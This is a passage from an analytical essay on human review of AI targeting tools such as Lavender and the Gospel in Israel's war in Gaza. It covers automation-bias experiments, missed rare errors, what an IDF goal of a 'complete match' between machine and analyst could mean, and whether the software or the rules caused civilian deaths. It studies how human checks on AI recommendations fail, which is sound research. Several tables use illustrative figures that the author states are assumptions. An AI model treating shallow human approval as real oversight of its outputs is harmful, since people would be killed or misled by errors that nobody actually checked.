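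Armies also tend to use faster software to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people using the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon program that helps to identify targets, performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed over 2,000 support staff. If the army had kept 200 of those posts for reviewers, those reviewers could have done 500 four-hour checks a day, and the staff would still have been much smaller than before.

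The enemy's actions set some deadlines for review. A rocket crew preparing to fire may be gone in five minutes, and it may kill people if a commander waits for a second source. The deadline is less clear for a junior militant whom the air force planned to bomb at home. He could move within an hour but would probably still belong to Hamas, so a reviewer could have spent four hours checking his membership earlier that week and checked only his location on the night of the strike.

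Faster tools can also lead commanders to set shorter deadlines. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia, the RUSI research fellow, said that commanders in the American and Israeli war against Iran were "facing a greater pressure to create targets more quickly". Sylvia had also noted a trade-off between speed and checking in Israel's case. In the RUSI commentary, he writes that commanders would probably want several people to cross-check a target before a strike, which would occupy many analysts and cancel some of the efficiency that AI had brought.

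Sylvia's 2025 essay for IEMed, a research institute in Barcelona, cites the number of targets struck as evidence that people were not meaningfully in control. That number alone is weak evidence, because 130 reviewers could in principle have kept up with it. It is strong evidence only when combined with the number of reviewers and the hours they worked, which the IDF has not published.

In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues doubt that people had only seconds to decide. They cite The Washington Post, which reported longer checks, but that reporting doesn't contradict B.'s account of his own work.

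### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to look for mistakes. Researchers in aviation first described automation bias, in which people use a machine's output as a shortcut in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". That description comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who later published one of the classic studies of the bias with fellow psychologist Mark Burdick in 1999.

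Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a house as a target because the Gospel suggested it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An analyst might miss that a family moved in last week because the occupancy software still shows a green light.

A reliable machine can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. B.'s account of why his unit shortened its checks fits this finding well.

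*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and put each into a standard category for how suspicious it looked. For each one, the radiologists also saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product. This category was right for the first 10 mammograms, so that they would learn to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

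| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The readers were trained professionals with the image in front of them. Even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. But the table compares good advice with bad advice, so part of the gap may be due to good advice helping. Readers with no advice might have scored below 80 per cent.

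The first ten mammograms played much the same part as the early sample check in Gaza, which gave officers a reason to trust Lavender.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is closer to the problem of false positives. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 sets of scans. They read each set once with AI and once without, and in some sets the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. In 30 readings of those sets, the inexperienced readers rated the scans unremarkable 19 times without AI but only 7 times with the false marking. The moderately experienced readers did so 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, while the very experienced readers did so 19 times in both conditions.

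The AI didn't sway the very experienced readers, which is encouraging, but that group was probably about three people, since the study split nine readers into three groups. Dratsch's experts did much worse. Experience seems to help, but it can't be relied on to remove the problem.

Warning people doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for people who perform ultrasound scans, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. An officer who has heard that Lavender is wrong one time in ten may still trust its output about a particular man.

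### Tests with a military task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries on a task closer to targeting. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and was right or wrong at random.

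Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

This result measures how much participants relied on the machine. It is weak evidence about mistakes, because changing an answer was sometimes correct. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds and guessing would be expected to get 2.5.

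Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could have worked out the right answer from the picture.

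After adjustment for age, sex and other differences, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. The cadets also responded more to how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when it was supposedly still in training. For the civilians the rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

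These results challenge the view that soldiers will approve whatever a machine tells them. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it. The difference may also have other causes. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, and people who know the answer have less reason to change it. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part.

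The result weakens an assumption in the earlier study. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason to expect military staff to behave differently on this task, but the cadets did.

### Can reviewers distrust the machine too much?

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of a machine's advice even when there is evidence that it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues report far more algorithm aversion than automation bias. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the analysed rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent.

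Kahn and colleagues' counting method probably makes distrust look more common than it was. Participants received AI advice in four of nine conditions, so 702 people playing five easy rounds each should have produced about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues analysed 1,592, so they seem to have included nearly every such round, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If a cadet gave the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it, the round would be counted as a rejection of correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the machine, but that doesn't account for rounds in which the AI agreed with them.

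The same counting may also understate automation bias, because wrong advice can't mislead someone who has already given the wrong answer. Among people who first answered correctly, the share who abandoned that answer is probably higher than 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the civilians.

Distrust of an automated system can still kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite mistake, too much trust, among crews using the Patriot air-defence system in 2003. The crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings, and errors in the system's tracking and identification contributed to two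 accidents that killed three people.

A reviewer who wrongly rejects a recommendation may leave a militant free to attack someone. B. and his colleagues had this risk in mind when they defended a fast process, and it shouldn't be ignored. But the army can reconsider a rejected recommendation if new evidence arrives, whereas it can't undo a strike on the wrong house.

### Errors that seldom appear

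Reviewers may also miss a mistake because they have stopped expecting one. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to search pictures for an object that is usually absent. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of the objects when 10 per cent of pictures or fewer contain one. For trained staff, the paper cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent among radiologists and 95 per cent among baggage screeners.

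This result is worrying for anyone reviewing a fairly accurate program, because the reviewer's job is to find its errors. If Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the people it marked, its errors were about as rare as the objects in those experiments. Reviewers who missed 40 per cent of the 3,700 wrong names at its peak would have let 1,480 through, even if they had looked at every file.

A more accurate program would still be an improvement, even if it made reviewers less attentive. If it were wrong about only 1 per cent of 37,000 people, and reviewers missed 80 per cent of those errors, they would approve about 300 wrong names. Nearly all of the accuracy would come from the program, because the reviewers would catch only about 70 errors.

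Boredom seems to be part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for objects that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and tracked when their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of the rarer objects to mind wandering. A reviewer who has just approved forty men in a row may likewise not be paying attention to the next one.

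Longer checks may not fix this. *Individual differences* describes seven ways researchers tried to help people find rare objects. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. The only method that worked was to insert bursts of trials in which the objects were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also led to more false alarms. Officers who used Lavender seldom got such feedback on junior suspects.

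The program's choice of cases can also affect the reviewer's judgement. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that when AI sorts scans by how likely they are to show cancer, a radiologist given a batch with unusually many cancers may unconsciously change how readily she calls a scan suspicious. Lavender's list was this kind of batch. If nine out of ten men on it really were militants, a reviewer could easily start to hear an ambiguous phone call as a militant's. Nobody has tested this with intelligence analysts, but they are probably susceptible too.

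### Are a person and a machine better together?

The usual argument for keeping a reviewer is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch the other's. In a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies note that recent studies cast doubt on this argument, because automation bias and algorithm aversion can both interfere.

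The evidence is more favourable when people using AI are compared with people working alone. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites studies in which radiologists did better with AI support than without it. *Responsible Use* describes pathologists whose overall performance improved with an AI assistant, although the assistant also led them into mistakes on hard cases. A better average can hide these mistakes, and hard cases are where a reviewer is most needed.

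For targeting, the answer also depends on what counts as better. Suppose Lavender marks 37,000 people as militants and is right in 90 per cent of cases. The army could approve everyone on the list, or it could have reviewers judge each case for themselves, with 80 per cent accuracy for both militants and civilians.

| | Everyone approved | Independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Militants approved | 33,300 | 26,640 |
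| Militants rejected | 0 | 6,660 |
| Civilians approved | 3,700 | 740 |
| Civilians rejected | 0 | 2,960 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 80% |

The reviewers lower the system's accuracy as it is ordinarily measured, so an engineer might recommend removing them. But they also spare 2,960 of the 3,700 civilians. As a result, the army doesn't attack 6,660 militants, a little over two for every civilian spared. Someone has to decide whether that trade-off is worth it, and they can't do so from an accuracy score.

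This benefit depends on the reviewers' independence. If they behaved like Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists, who were correct about 20 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, they would catch only 740 of the civilians and approve the other 2,960.

A reviewer's check is also more useful if he has information that the program lacks. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, argues that the military should want machines whose skills complement those of people instead of duplicating them. If a program scores a man by his phone contacts, a soldier with good Arabic who listens to what the man says about his work adds much more than a reviewer who looks through the same contacts again, however carefully.

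### How closely does this resemble a targeting room?

None of these experiments involved intelligence analysts reviewing real targets. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that Dratsch's figures don't apply directly even to ordinary radiology, because the AI was simulated. The simulated AI was also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, three times the error rate that Abraham's sources gave for Lavender. *Responsible Use* treats even the step from mammograms to ultrasound scans as an extrapolation, and the step to air strikes is much bigger.

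Analysts have some advantages over the people in these studies. They know the subject, and the rules allow them to open other files or ask a colleague. They also know that a mistake may kill a family, which should make them more careful than the West Point participants, who were offered a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the marks for a course for completing the survey.

The reviewers' task is harder in other ways. A radiologist can find the right answer by looking closely at the mammogram, and the cadets could find it in the shape of the wings. But a reviewer may study a file for an hour without learning that the man named in it has given his phone to his brother. Many of the Israeli analysts were also exhausted or grieving, and some had superiors who shouted for more targets.

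Pressure from superiors to approve targets may matter more than anything the experiments measured. Participants could reject the machine's advice, and nobody minded if they did. Abraham's sources said that officers had to treat Lavender's output much like an order. An officer who approves a name for that reason may doubt the machine, so he may not have automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that if an army's procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the senior levels of the organisation and not with the individual operator. They suggest that researchers could study this with teams in a laboratory. Such an experiment would need someone to play a superior who presses the team to approve more targets.

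## What would a "complete match" between machine and human require?

On 2 November 2023, less than four weeks into the war, the IDF published a short statement about the Gospel on its website. Foreign media largely overlooked it at the time. In the translation in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel’s “Gospel”* (2023), the system produces a recommendation for "the researcher", and the goal is a "complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification performed by a person".

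A person and a machine can match because both are right, because both made the same mistake, or because the person went along with the machine, so a match alone doesn't show that the recommendation was correct.

### What the IDF wrote

Most foreign readers saw the IDF's sentence in translation, so its exact wording is weak evidence. The "researcher" is the reviewer, whom the IDF's later English paper calls an intelligence analyst. The word "identification" matters more. Defense Mirror summarizes the process as the system finding a location and human intelligence confirming it, but confirming is a smaller job than identifying. Identifying a weapons store means working out from the evidence what the building is, while confirming one means starting with that answer and looking for reasons to doubt it.

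RUSI's first commentary paraphrases the goal as a match, "prior to a strike", between the Gospel's recommendation and the analyst's. The quoted words are not in Defense Mirror's translation, and they make the goal sound more like a condition for attacking.

Neither version specifies when the person makes the identification. If an analyst identifies a house before seeing the machine's answer, a match means that two judgements agreed, but if she sees the answer first, it may mean only that she didn't object. The IDF's June 2024 paper, which no longer contains the phrase "complete match", is clearer that the machine's answer comes first, since the analyst reaches a conclusion "after considering the suggestions by the system" and independently examining their basis.

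### A rule, a test of the software or an instruction to agree

RUSI's paraphrase suggests a rule that the air force may strike only targets that both the machine and a person have identified. Taken literally, this would forbid strikes on targets that only a person had found. That can't have been the practice, since most of the targets struck in 2021 apparently did not come from the Gospel. The IDF's later paper requires something close to a weaker rule, that a person must identify whatever the machine recommends. This rule is sensible, but it guarantees a match for every recommended target that the air force strikes, even if the reviewer only glanced at the file. A perfect record would therefore show only that someone had approved each target.

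The statement also calls the match a goal, and armies don't usually describe their rules that way. The wording better fits a performance goal for the software, because the statement mentions the match when describing what the system produces. Developers often test a program by comparing its answers with a person's. On this reading, a mismatch is treated as the software's error, and the engineers should investigate the cause.

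This is a reasonable way to improve software, but the person's answers may be wrong too, and a program that matched them perfectly would copy the mistakes. Gary Beckett, a retired American F-15 pilot who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, told AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, about trying to validate targets. He would see someone with an object over one shoulder and find it hard to tell whether it was a rocket-propelled grenade or a farming tool.

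A program can also improve its match rate by suggesting only easy targets. If it recommended ten rocket launchers standing in the open, analysts would agree with all ten but learn almost nothing from the software. The developers would need to count the targets that people found and the machine missed, as well as the recommendations that people rejected. JINSA found that the IDF hadn't kept records of rejected intelligence, which suggests that the IDF would have struggled to calculate a match rate in 2021.

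The goal could also mean that reviewers should agree with the machine. The statement contains no such instruction, and the IDF's later rules forbid reviewers to rely on the machine alone. But an analyst who hears that the goal is a complete match could easily conclude that each rejection is a small failure, particularly if her superior is asking why the list is short.

"Complete match" most likely refers to a performance goal for the software. In a busy unit, though, reviewers could come to treat it as an instruction to agree with the software, even if nobody gave that order. A factory that aims for zero accidents has a similar problem, because its managers can bring the recorded number to zero by making the machines safer or by discouraging workers from reporting injuries.

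### When two people agree and both are wrong

Two people can agree on an identification and both be wrong. White (2018) describes the case of Steve Talley, whom police in the United States arrested after a series of bank robberies in 2014. His estranged ex-wife identified him as the robber in security camera footage, and an FBI facial examiner later agreed with her, but he was not the robber. Talley suffered extensive injuries in the arrest, spent almost two months in maximum security detention, lost his job and was homeless for a time.

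The examiner who gave the second opinion was a trained specialist, but if the robber looked like Talley on camera, the same resemblance could have misled both the examiner and whoever identified him first. Fingerprints would have been a better check because a man who looks like Talley would still have different fingerprints.

Agreement between the machine and the reviewer is good evidence only if their judgements are independent and each is accurate. The judgements are independent if a mistake by the machine doesn't make the reviewer more likely to make the same mistake. Accuracy is also necessary because a reviewer who tossed a coin for each recommendation would be independent of the machine but useless as a check.

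### A thousand recommendations

A numerical example shows the difference between agreement and accuracy. It uses 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, the error rate that Abraham's sources reported for Lavender. How many errors each reviewer catches, and how many correct recommendations each one rejects, are assumptions because nobody has published real figures.

One reviewer works from separate evidence, such as a fresh informant's report, and catches 80 of the wrong recommendations. Another sees only the data that the machine used and catches 20. Both also reject 45 good recommendations. A third checks only whether the target is male, as B. said he did, and catches 5 wrong ones. The last row shows what would happen without any checks.

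| Basis of the review | Wrong ones caught | Good ones rejected | Approved | Agreement with the machine | Wrong targets among those approved | Reviewer's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 80 | 45 | 875 | 87.5% | 20 (2.3%) | 93.5% |
| The machine's data | 20 | 45 | 935 | 93.5% | 80 (8.6%) | 87.5% |
| The target's sex | 5 | 0 | 995 | 99.5% | 95 (9.5%) | 90.5% |
| No check | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 100 (10%) | 90% |

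The reviewer with separate evidence approves 875 targets, of which 855 are good and 20 are wrong. She agrees with the machine least often and leaves by far the fewest errors. A manager who ranked these reviewers by how often they matched the machine would put her last and would put first the reviewer who does nothing, since only that reviewer matches it completely.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a reviewer is careful, either. The reviewer who flips a coin would agree with the machine only half the time, approving about 450 good targets and 50 wrong ones, so 10 per cent of the approved targets would still be wrong.

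A better measure is how much more readily a reviewer approves good recommendations than wrong ones:

odds that an approved target is right = odds before review × (share of good ones approved ÷ share of wrong ones approved)

Before review, the odds that a recommendation is good are 900 to 100, or 9 to 1. The reviewer with separate evidence approves 95 per cent of the good recommendations and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so her approval multiplies the odds by 4.75, to about 43 to 1. The reviewer with the machine's data approves 95 per cent of the good ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so approval raises the odds to about 11 to 1. Approval by the reviewer who checks the target's sex raises them to about 9.5 to 1.

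The formula also shows why the machine has to be accurate. Suppose it picked houses at random and only 3 in 100 had a military use. Even with separate evidence and the same approval rates, the best reviewer would approve about 29 military houses and 194 others in every 1,000. The machine and the reviewer would agree on all 223 of those houses, but 87 per cent of them would have no military use.

### Why a reviewer repeats the machine's mistake

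The reviewer who sees only the machine's data may be as clever and careful as the one with separate evidence, but he can't catch false records because nothing in front of him contradicts them. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations come from a false record, such as a phone number attached to the wrong man, and 40 come from a bad inference, such as treating a taxi driver's calls as a militant's. If he spots half of the bad inferences, he catches 20 wrong recommendations. With unlimited time, he could catch all 40, but he would still approve the other 60 wrong targets, about 6.6 per cent of everything he approved.

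Some of those false records may come from the analysts who first sorted the intelligence. Their mistakes reach both the machine and the reviewer, and when the two agree, the false records look more certain. The Jerusalem Post's summary of The Washington Post's investigation mentions a debate among senior IDF officers about the quality of the intelligence. Any good reason to doubt the intelligence would also be a reason to distrust matches based on it.

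A reviewer with good evidence of her own can still repeat the machine's mistake if she has seen its answer first. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the first answer they get and don't move far enough away from it. Anchoring is related to automation bias, but the first answer can just as easily come from a colleague. It matters in cases like Beckett's man with something over his shoulder, where a reviewer who has read a file describing him as an armed militant is more likely to see the object as a weapon, while one who hasn't read it may think of a hoe.

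Reviewers may also approve a recommendation that they privately doubt. If an approval takes one click and a rejection takes a written explanation and an argument with a superior, a tired analyst will approve some doubtful cases to avoid the extra work and conflict. A commander reading the file can't tell those approvals from real agreement.

### What a match would have to include

For a match to be good evidence, the person should reach a conclusion before seeing the machine's. The simplest way is for analysts to identify targets first and then compare their results with the software's, but this means they have to search without the tool meant to save them time.

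Blind review would keep most of the software's benefit. The software could still collect the intercepts and photographs about a house, but the reviewer would not see its conclusion. She would also need to review some houses that the software had not recommended, because otherwise she could guess that every file was a recommendation. If these houses made up a fifth of the files, a review of 1,000 recommendations would involve 1,250 files. That 25 per cent increase in work seems modest compared with the risk of bombing the wrong family.

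Those extra files would also make the match rate more meaningful. When reviewers see only people the machine has marked as targets, a reviewer who approves everyone has a perfect match rate. If the files also included 1,000 people whom the machine did not mark, half of them men, a reviewer who checks only sex would approve about 500 of them. His agreement with the machine would fall from 99.5 per cent to about 75 per cent.

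The reviewer also needs evidence that the machine didn't use. The IDF requires analysts to consult additional sources only when these are relevant, but a second source about a house would seem to be relevant in every case. Finding one may be difficult, because the more intelligence the algorithms search, the less remains for a separate check. The IDF could reserve some sources, such as informants' reports, for reviewers. The software would then make more mistakes, but reviewers would have a better chance of catching them. Otherwise, someone has to collect new evidence, perhaps by sending a drone over the house or asking an informant who lives nearby.

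A complete match also requires the machine and the analyst to apply the same test, and the IDF's account suggests that they may not. The IDF says the Gospel points analysts to objects with "greater potential of a military affiliation with a terror group". The analyst has to decide whether the object makes an effective contribution to military action. If a Hamas commander owned a flat and rented it to a dentist, the machine could correctly link the flat to Hamas, and the analyst would still be right to reject it as a target. That would count as a mismatch, although neither had made a mistake.

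The opposite case is more dangerous. If Lavender marks a rescue worker because of his links to the Hamas government, and the reviewer checks only that those links exist, the two match even though the links don't establish that he belongs to the military wing. A useful record would show which claim they matched on: that this man is the one in the file, that he is a fighter, or that he is carrying the phone.

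Reviewers must be free to reject recommendations, and their rejections must count. The IDF hasn't explained what happens after a disagreement. Sending the recommendation back for more intelligence would preserve the check, but passing it to other analysts until someone approves it would make the check much weaker. An independent reviewer who accepts 20 per cent of wrong recommendations lets through 20 of the 100 wrong ones in the example. With up to three such reviewers, and only one approval needed, 49 would get through. If two reviewers both had to approve, only 4 would get through, but the army would also lose about 88 good targets instead of 45. A second officer who reads only the first analyst's file isn't independent, so adding him would stop far fewer wrong recommendations than these figures suggest.

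Finally, someone has to compare both answers with the truth. This is difficult in an intelligence war but possible in some cases. After ground troops captured part of Gaza, they could have searched buildings that the Gospel had suggested and the air force had not bombed. Fighters might have emptied some of them by then, so an empty basement would not always mean a mistake. To check recommendations of people, investigators could use captured membership records, though these go out of date.

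The IDF could also put files with known mistakes among the real recommendations, block the planted files from going any further, and count how many the reviewers catch. It would need a fair number of these files to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers caught 16 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 per cent. If they caught 80 of 100, the range would narrow to about 71 to 87 per cent.

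### Could a good system earn high agreement?

A defender of the IDF's goal could accept all of this and still think the goal is right. If engineers study every mismatch and correct the software, its recommendations should improve, and careful reviewers should reject fewer of them. It would be perverse to criticise an army because its analysts agreed with a machine that was nearly always right. Reviewers can also learn from the machine. An analyst who wrongly rejected several camouflaged launchers might recognise the next one.

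If the software improved until only 10 of its 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the reviewer with separate evidence would agree with it about 94 per cent of the time, up from 87.5 per cent. She would approve only 2 of the wrong targets, about 0.2 per cent of all her approvals.

But the reviewer who saw only the machine's data also agreed about 94 per cent of the time, and he was checking the original, much worse software. He let 80 wrong targets through. The same match rate can therefore result from an excellent system or from a bad one with a weak check.

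Even if the machine were perfect, the reviewer who has separate evidence would agree with it only 95 per cent of the time, because she wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good recommendations. Her agreement can rise above that only if she gets better at recognising good targets or stops being independent. An army that reported 99 per cent agreement and said its reviewers were independent would need to show that they hardly ever rejected a good target. That would be hard to believe with intelligence as patchy as Israel's was on junior militants.

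Several tests could show whether reviewers agree with the machine because they have checked its answers and found them right, or because they defer to it. The planted mistakes are the most direct test, since reviewers who check should catch most of them and reviewers who defer should miss most. Blind review is almost as useful. If reviewers agree with the machine 94 per cent of the time when they can see its answer and 93 per cent when they can't, they are probably making up their own minds. If the rate drops to 70 per cent when they can't see it, much of the agreement came from knowing the machine's answer.

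The IDF could run another test on old records, if it kept them. On days when officers ran short of names and accepted lower Lavender scores, the lists should have contained more mistakes, so reviewers who were really checking should have rejected more people on those days. The table uses the approval rates from the earlier example and assumes, for illustration, that 40 per cent of the extra names were wrong.

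| Basis of the review | Agreement on the original names (10% wrong) | Agreement on the extra names (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 87.5% | 65% |
| The target's sex | 99.5% | 98% |

Review produces a large drop if it is a real check and hardly any if it is a formality. It would also help to know when agreement changed. A rise after engineers corrected a known fault may reflect better recommendations from the software. A rise in the week when superiors demanded more targets, with no change to the program, would be much harder to defend.

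The IDF would have to calculate these rates separately for each unit. If one unit worked from separate evidence and another checked only the target's sex, and each reviewed 1,000 recommendations, their combined agreement would be 93.5 per cent. That average would not show that 95 of the 115 wrong targets came from the second unit. This matters for Gaza because officers told The New York Times that some units confirmed a man's membership from his own words, while others accepted a Lavender listing.

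The IDF has not published a match rate for any unit, so it is impossible to say how close it came to its goal or what a match involved. Sylvia's view changed as more testimony appeared. The first commentary gave the Gospel a limited role, but in RUSI's later one Sylvia concedes that the reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions, and concludes that the evidence suggests the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Sylvia adds that outsiders can't fully verify the reported claims without full access to the IDF's systems. They would also need the reviewers' records, because the systems would show what the machine recommended but not why a person agreed.

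## Did the software or the rules set by people cause the harm?

A reviewer who caught every mistaken identity would still have approved strikes that killed civilians, because the army's rules allowed some civilian deaths. Critics and defenders of the army disagree about how much of the death toll in Gaza came from those rules and how much from the software.

### Means, rules or precision

Ben Daniel blames both Israel's leaders and the software. He argues that the leaders intended mass killing from the beginning and used AI to carry it out. Without the tools, he writes, they could not have killed on this scale or had the killing legally approved as thousands of separate strikes.

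David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, told a webinar that if things are going wrong, "it's because human beings have the wrong rules ...". Harding, in *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors*, reports that Omand also warned against jumping to conclusions, since the Israeli military had given nobody independent access to its systems. This fair warning also applies to Omand's own remark, because he couldn't know whether the machines were working properly.

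+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* quotes experts who mostly agree with Omand that people made the decisions. One of them, the technology reporter Brian Merchant, is closer to Ben Daniel's view. He says AI gives armies a rationale for being more violent and careless than they could otherwise justify.

The IDF says better analysis makes strikes more precise. In its November 2023 statement on the Gospel, a senior intelligence official said the system helped cause great damage to the enemy and "minimal damage to non-combatants".

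These claims can all be partly true, because Ben Daniel is explaining the number of strikes, Omand is assigning responsibility and the IDF is describing the quality of each strike. One way to test them is to ask what would have happened under the same rules without the software, and under the earlier rules with it.

### What the rules allowed

Two of the officers Abraham interviewed said that in the first weeks of the war the army limited how many civilians it could kill along with each junior militant. One put the limit at 20 and the other at 15. They said the army had previously accepted no civilian deaths when it attacked men of that rank. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, which fell to five and then rose again. But he also said his team barely counted the people in each house that first week, so the initial limit may have had little effect.

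For comparison, Abraham cites Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Gersten said the limit on expected civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

A limit is a maximum, so it doesn't show how many people a typical strike killed. Multiplying the 37,000 people on Lavender's list by the limit of 20 would give 740,000 deaths, about a third of Gaza's population.

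The army also chose to attack these men at home. Abraham's sources said it did so routinely, usually at night, in houses where no military activity took place. Surveillance could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family home, so the men were easier to find there than anywhere else. One officer, A., said a typical calculation was one Hamas member and ten civilians, usually women and children.

Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," said one of them, C. If such a man lived in a high-rise, the army left him alone, because attacking him would have required an expensive bomb that can destroy a single floor. If he lived in a low building, the army could use a cheaper, unguided bomb to bring the whole building down on everyone inside, including any neighbours.

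Guided bombs can also kill many bystanders. RUSI's commentary distinguishes precision (hitting the intended point) from discrimination (hitting only the intended target). A 2,000-pound guided bomb may land exactly where the pilot aimed it and still kill people in the surrounding houses.

The New York Times also found evidence, independent of Abraham's six officers, that the army loosened its rules. Kingsley reports that the newspaper checked the military orders it had seen with officers who knew their content. It found that Israel vastly expanded the set of targets for pre-emptive strikes and raised the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in each attack. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks. In its reply, the IDF says that a threshold only determines which commander must approve a strike. It disputes how officers applied the limits but does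 not deny that there were limits.

### 15,000 targets in 35 days

According to an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that Ben Daniel cites, Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, told ministers about 48 hours into the war that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it hadn't hit 5,000. Halevi answered that the army didn't have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu said, and told him to bring down buildings.

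If the account is accurate, the pressure for more bombing came from the head of the government, and the need for approved targets was holding the air force back. The account doesn't establish that Halevi obeyed, or that the army turned to AI because of this conversation.

The IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November. The table compares this with earlier campaigns, using figures from +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. The daily rates are the number of targets divided by the number of days in each campaign.

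| Campaign | Days | Targets attacked | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| May 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 7 October to 10 November 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The 2023 total is more than twice the 2014 total and was reached in about two thirds of the time. JINSA's count for 2014 was far lower, about 1,500, so the sources probably define "target" differently.

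Abraham told Democracy Now! (2023) that, according to army sources, the targeting directorate had used AI tools to create 12,000 targets in the war. If that number and the count of 15,000 targets attacked are both right, at least 3,000 of the targets attacked came from elsewhere, such as troops on the ground or the target bank that the IDF had filled before the war.

The bombing was also fastest at the start. In the first five days the IDF struck 2,687 targets, or about 537 a day, compared with about 410 a day over the next 30 days. The army did not approve general use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war, so that approval can't explain the early pace. The IDF counted 1,329 of these early targets as "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army bombed such buildings mainly to shock civilians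 into putting pressure on Hamas.

Senior officers did not claim much precision at the time. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, said it had attacked whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner", though he insisted that every attack had a military target. In one English translation, the IDF's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said the emphasis was on damage and not on accuracy. Lucy Suchman, writing for the AI Now Institute, argues that this admission should trouble anyone who has defended data-driven targeting as making war more accurate.

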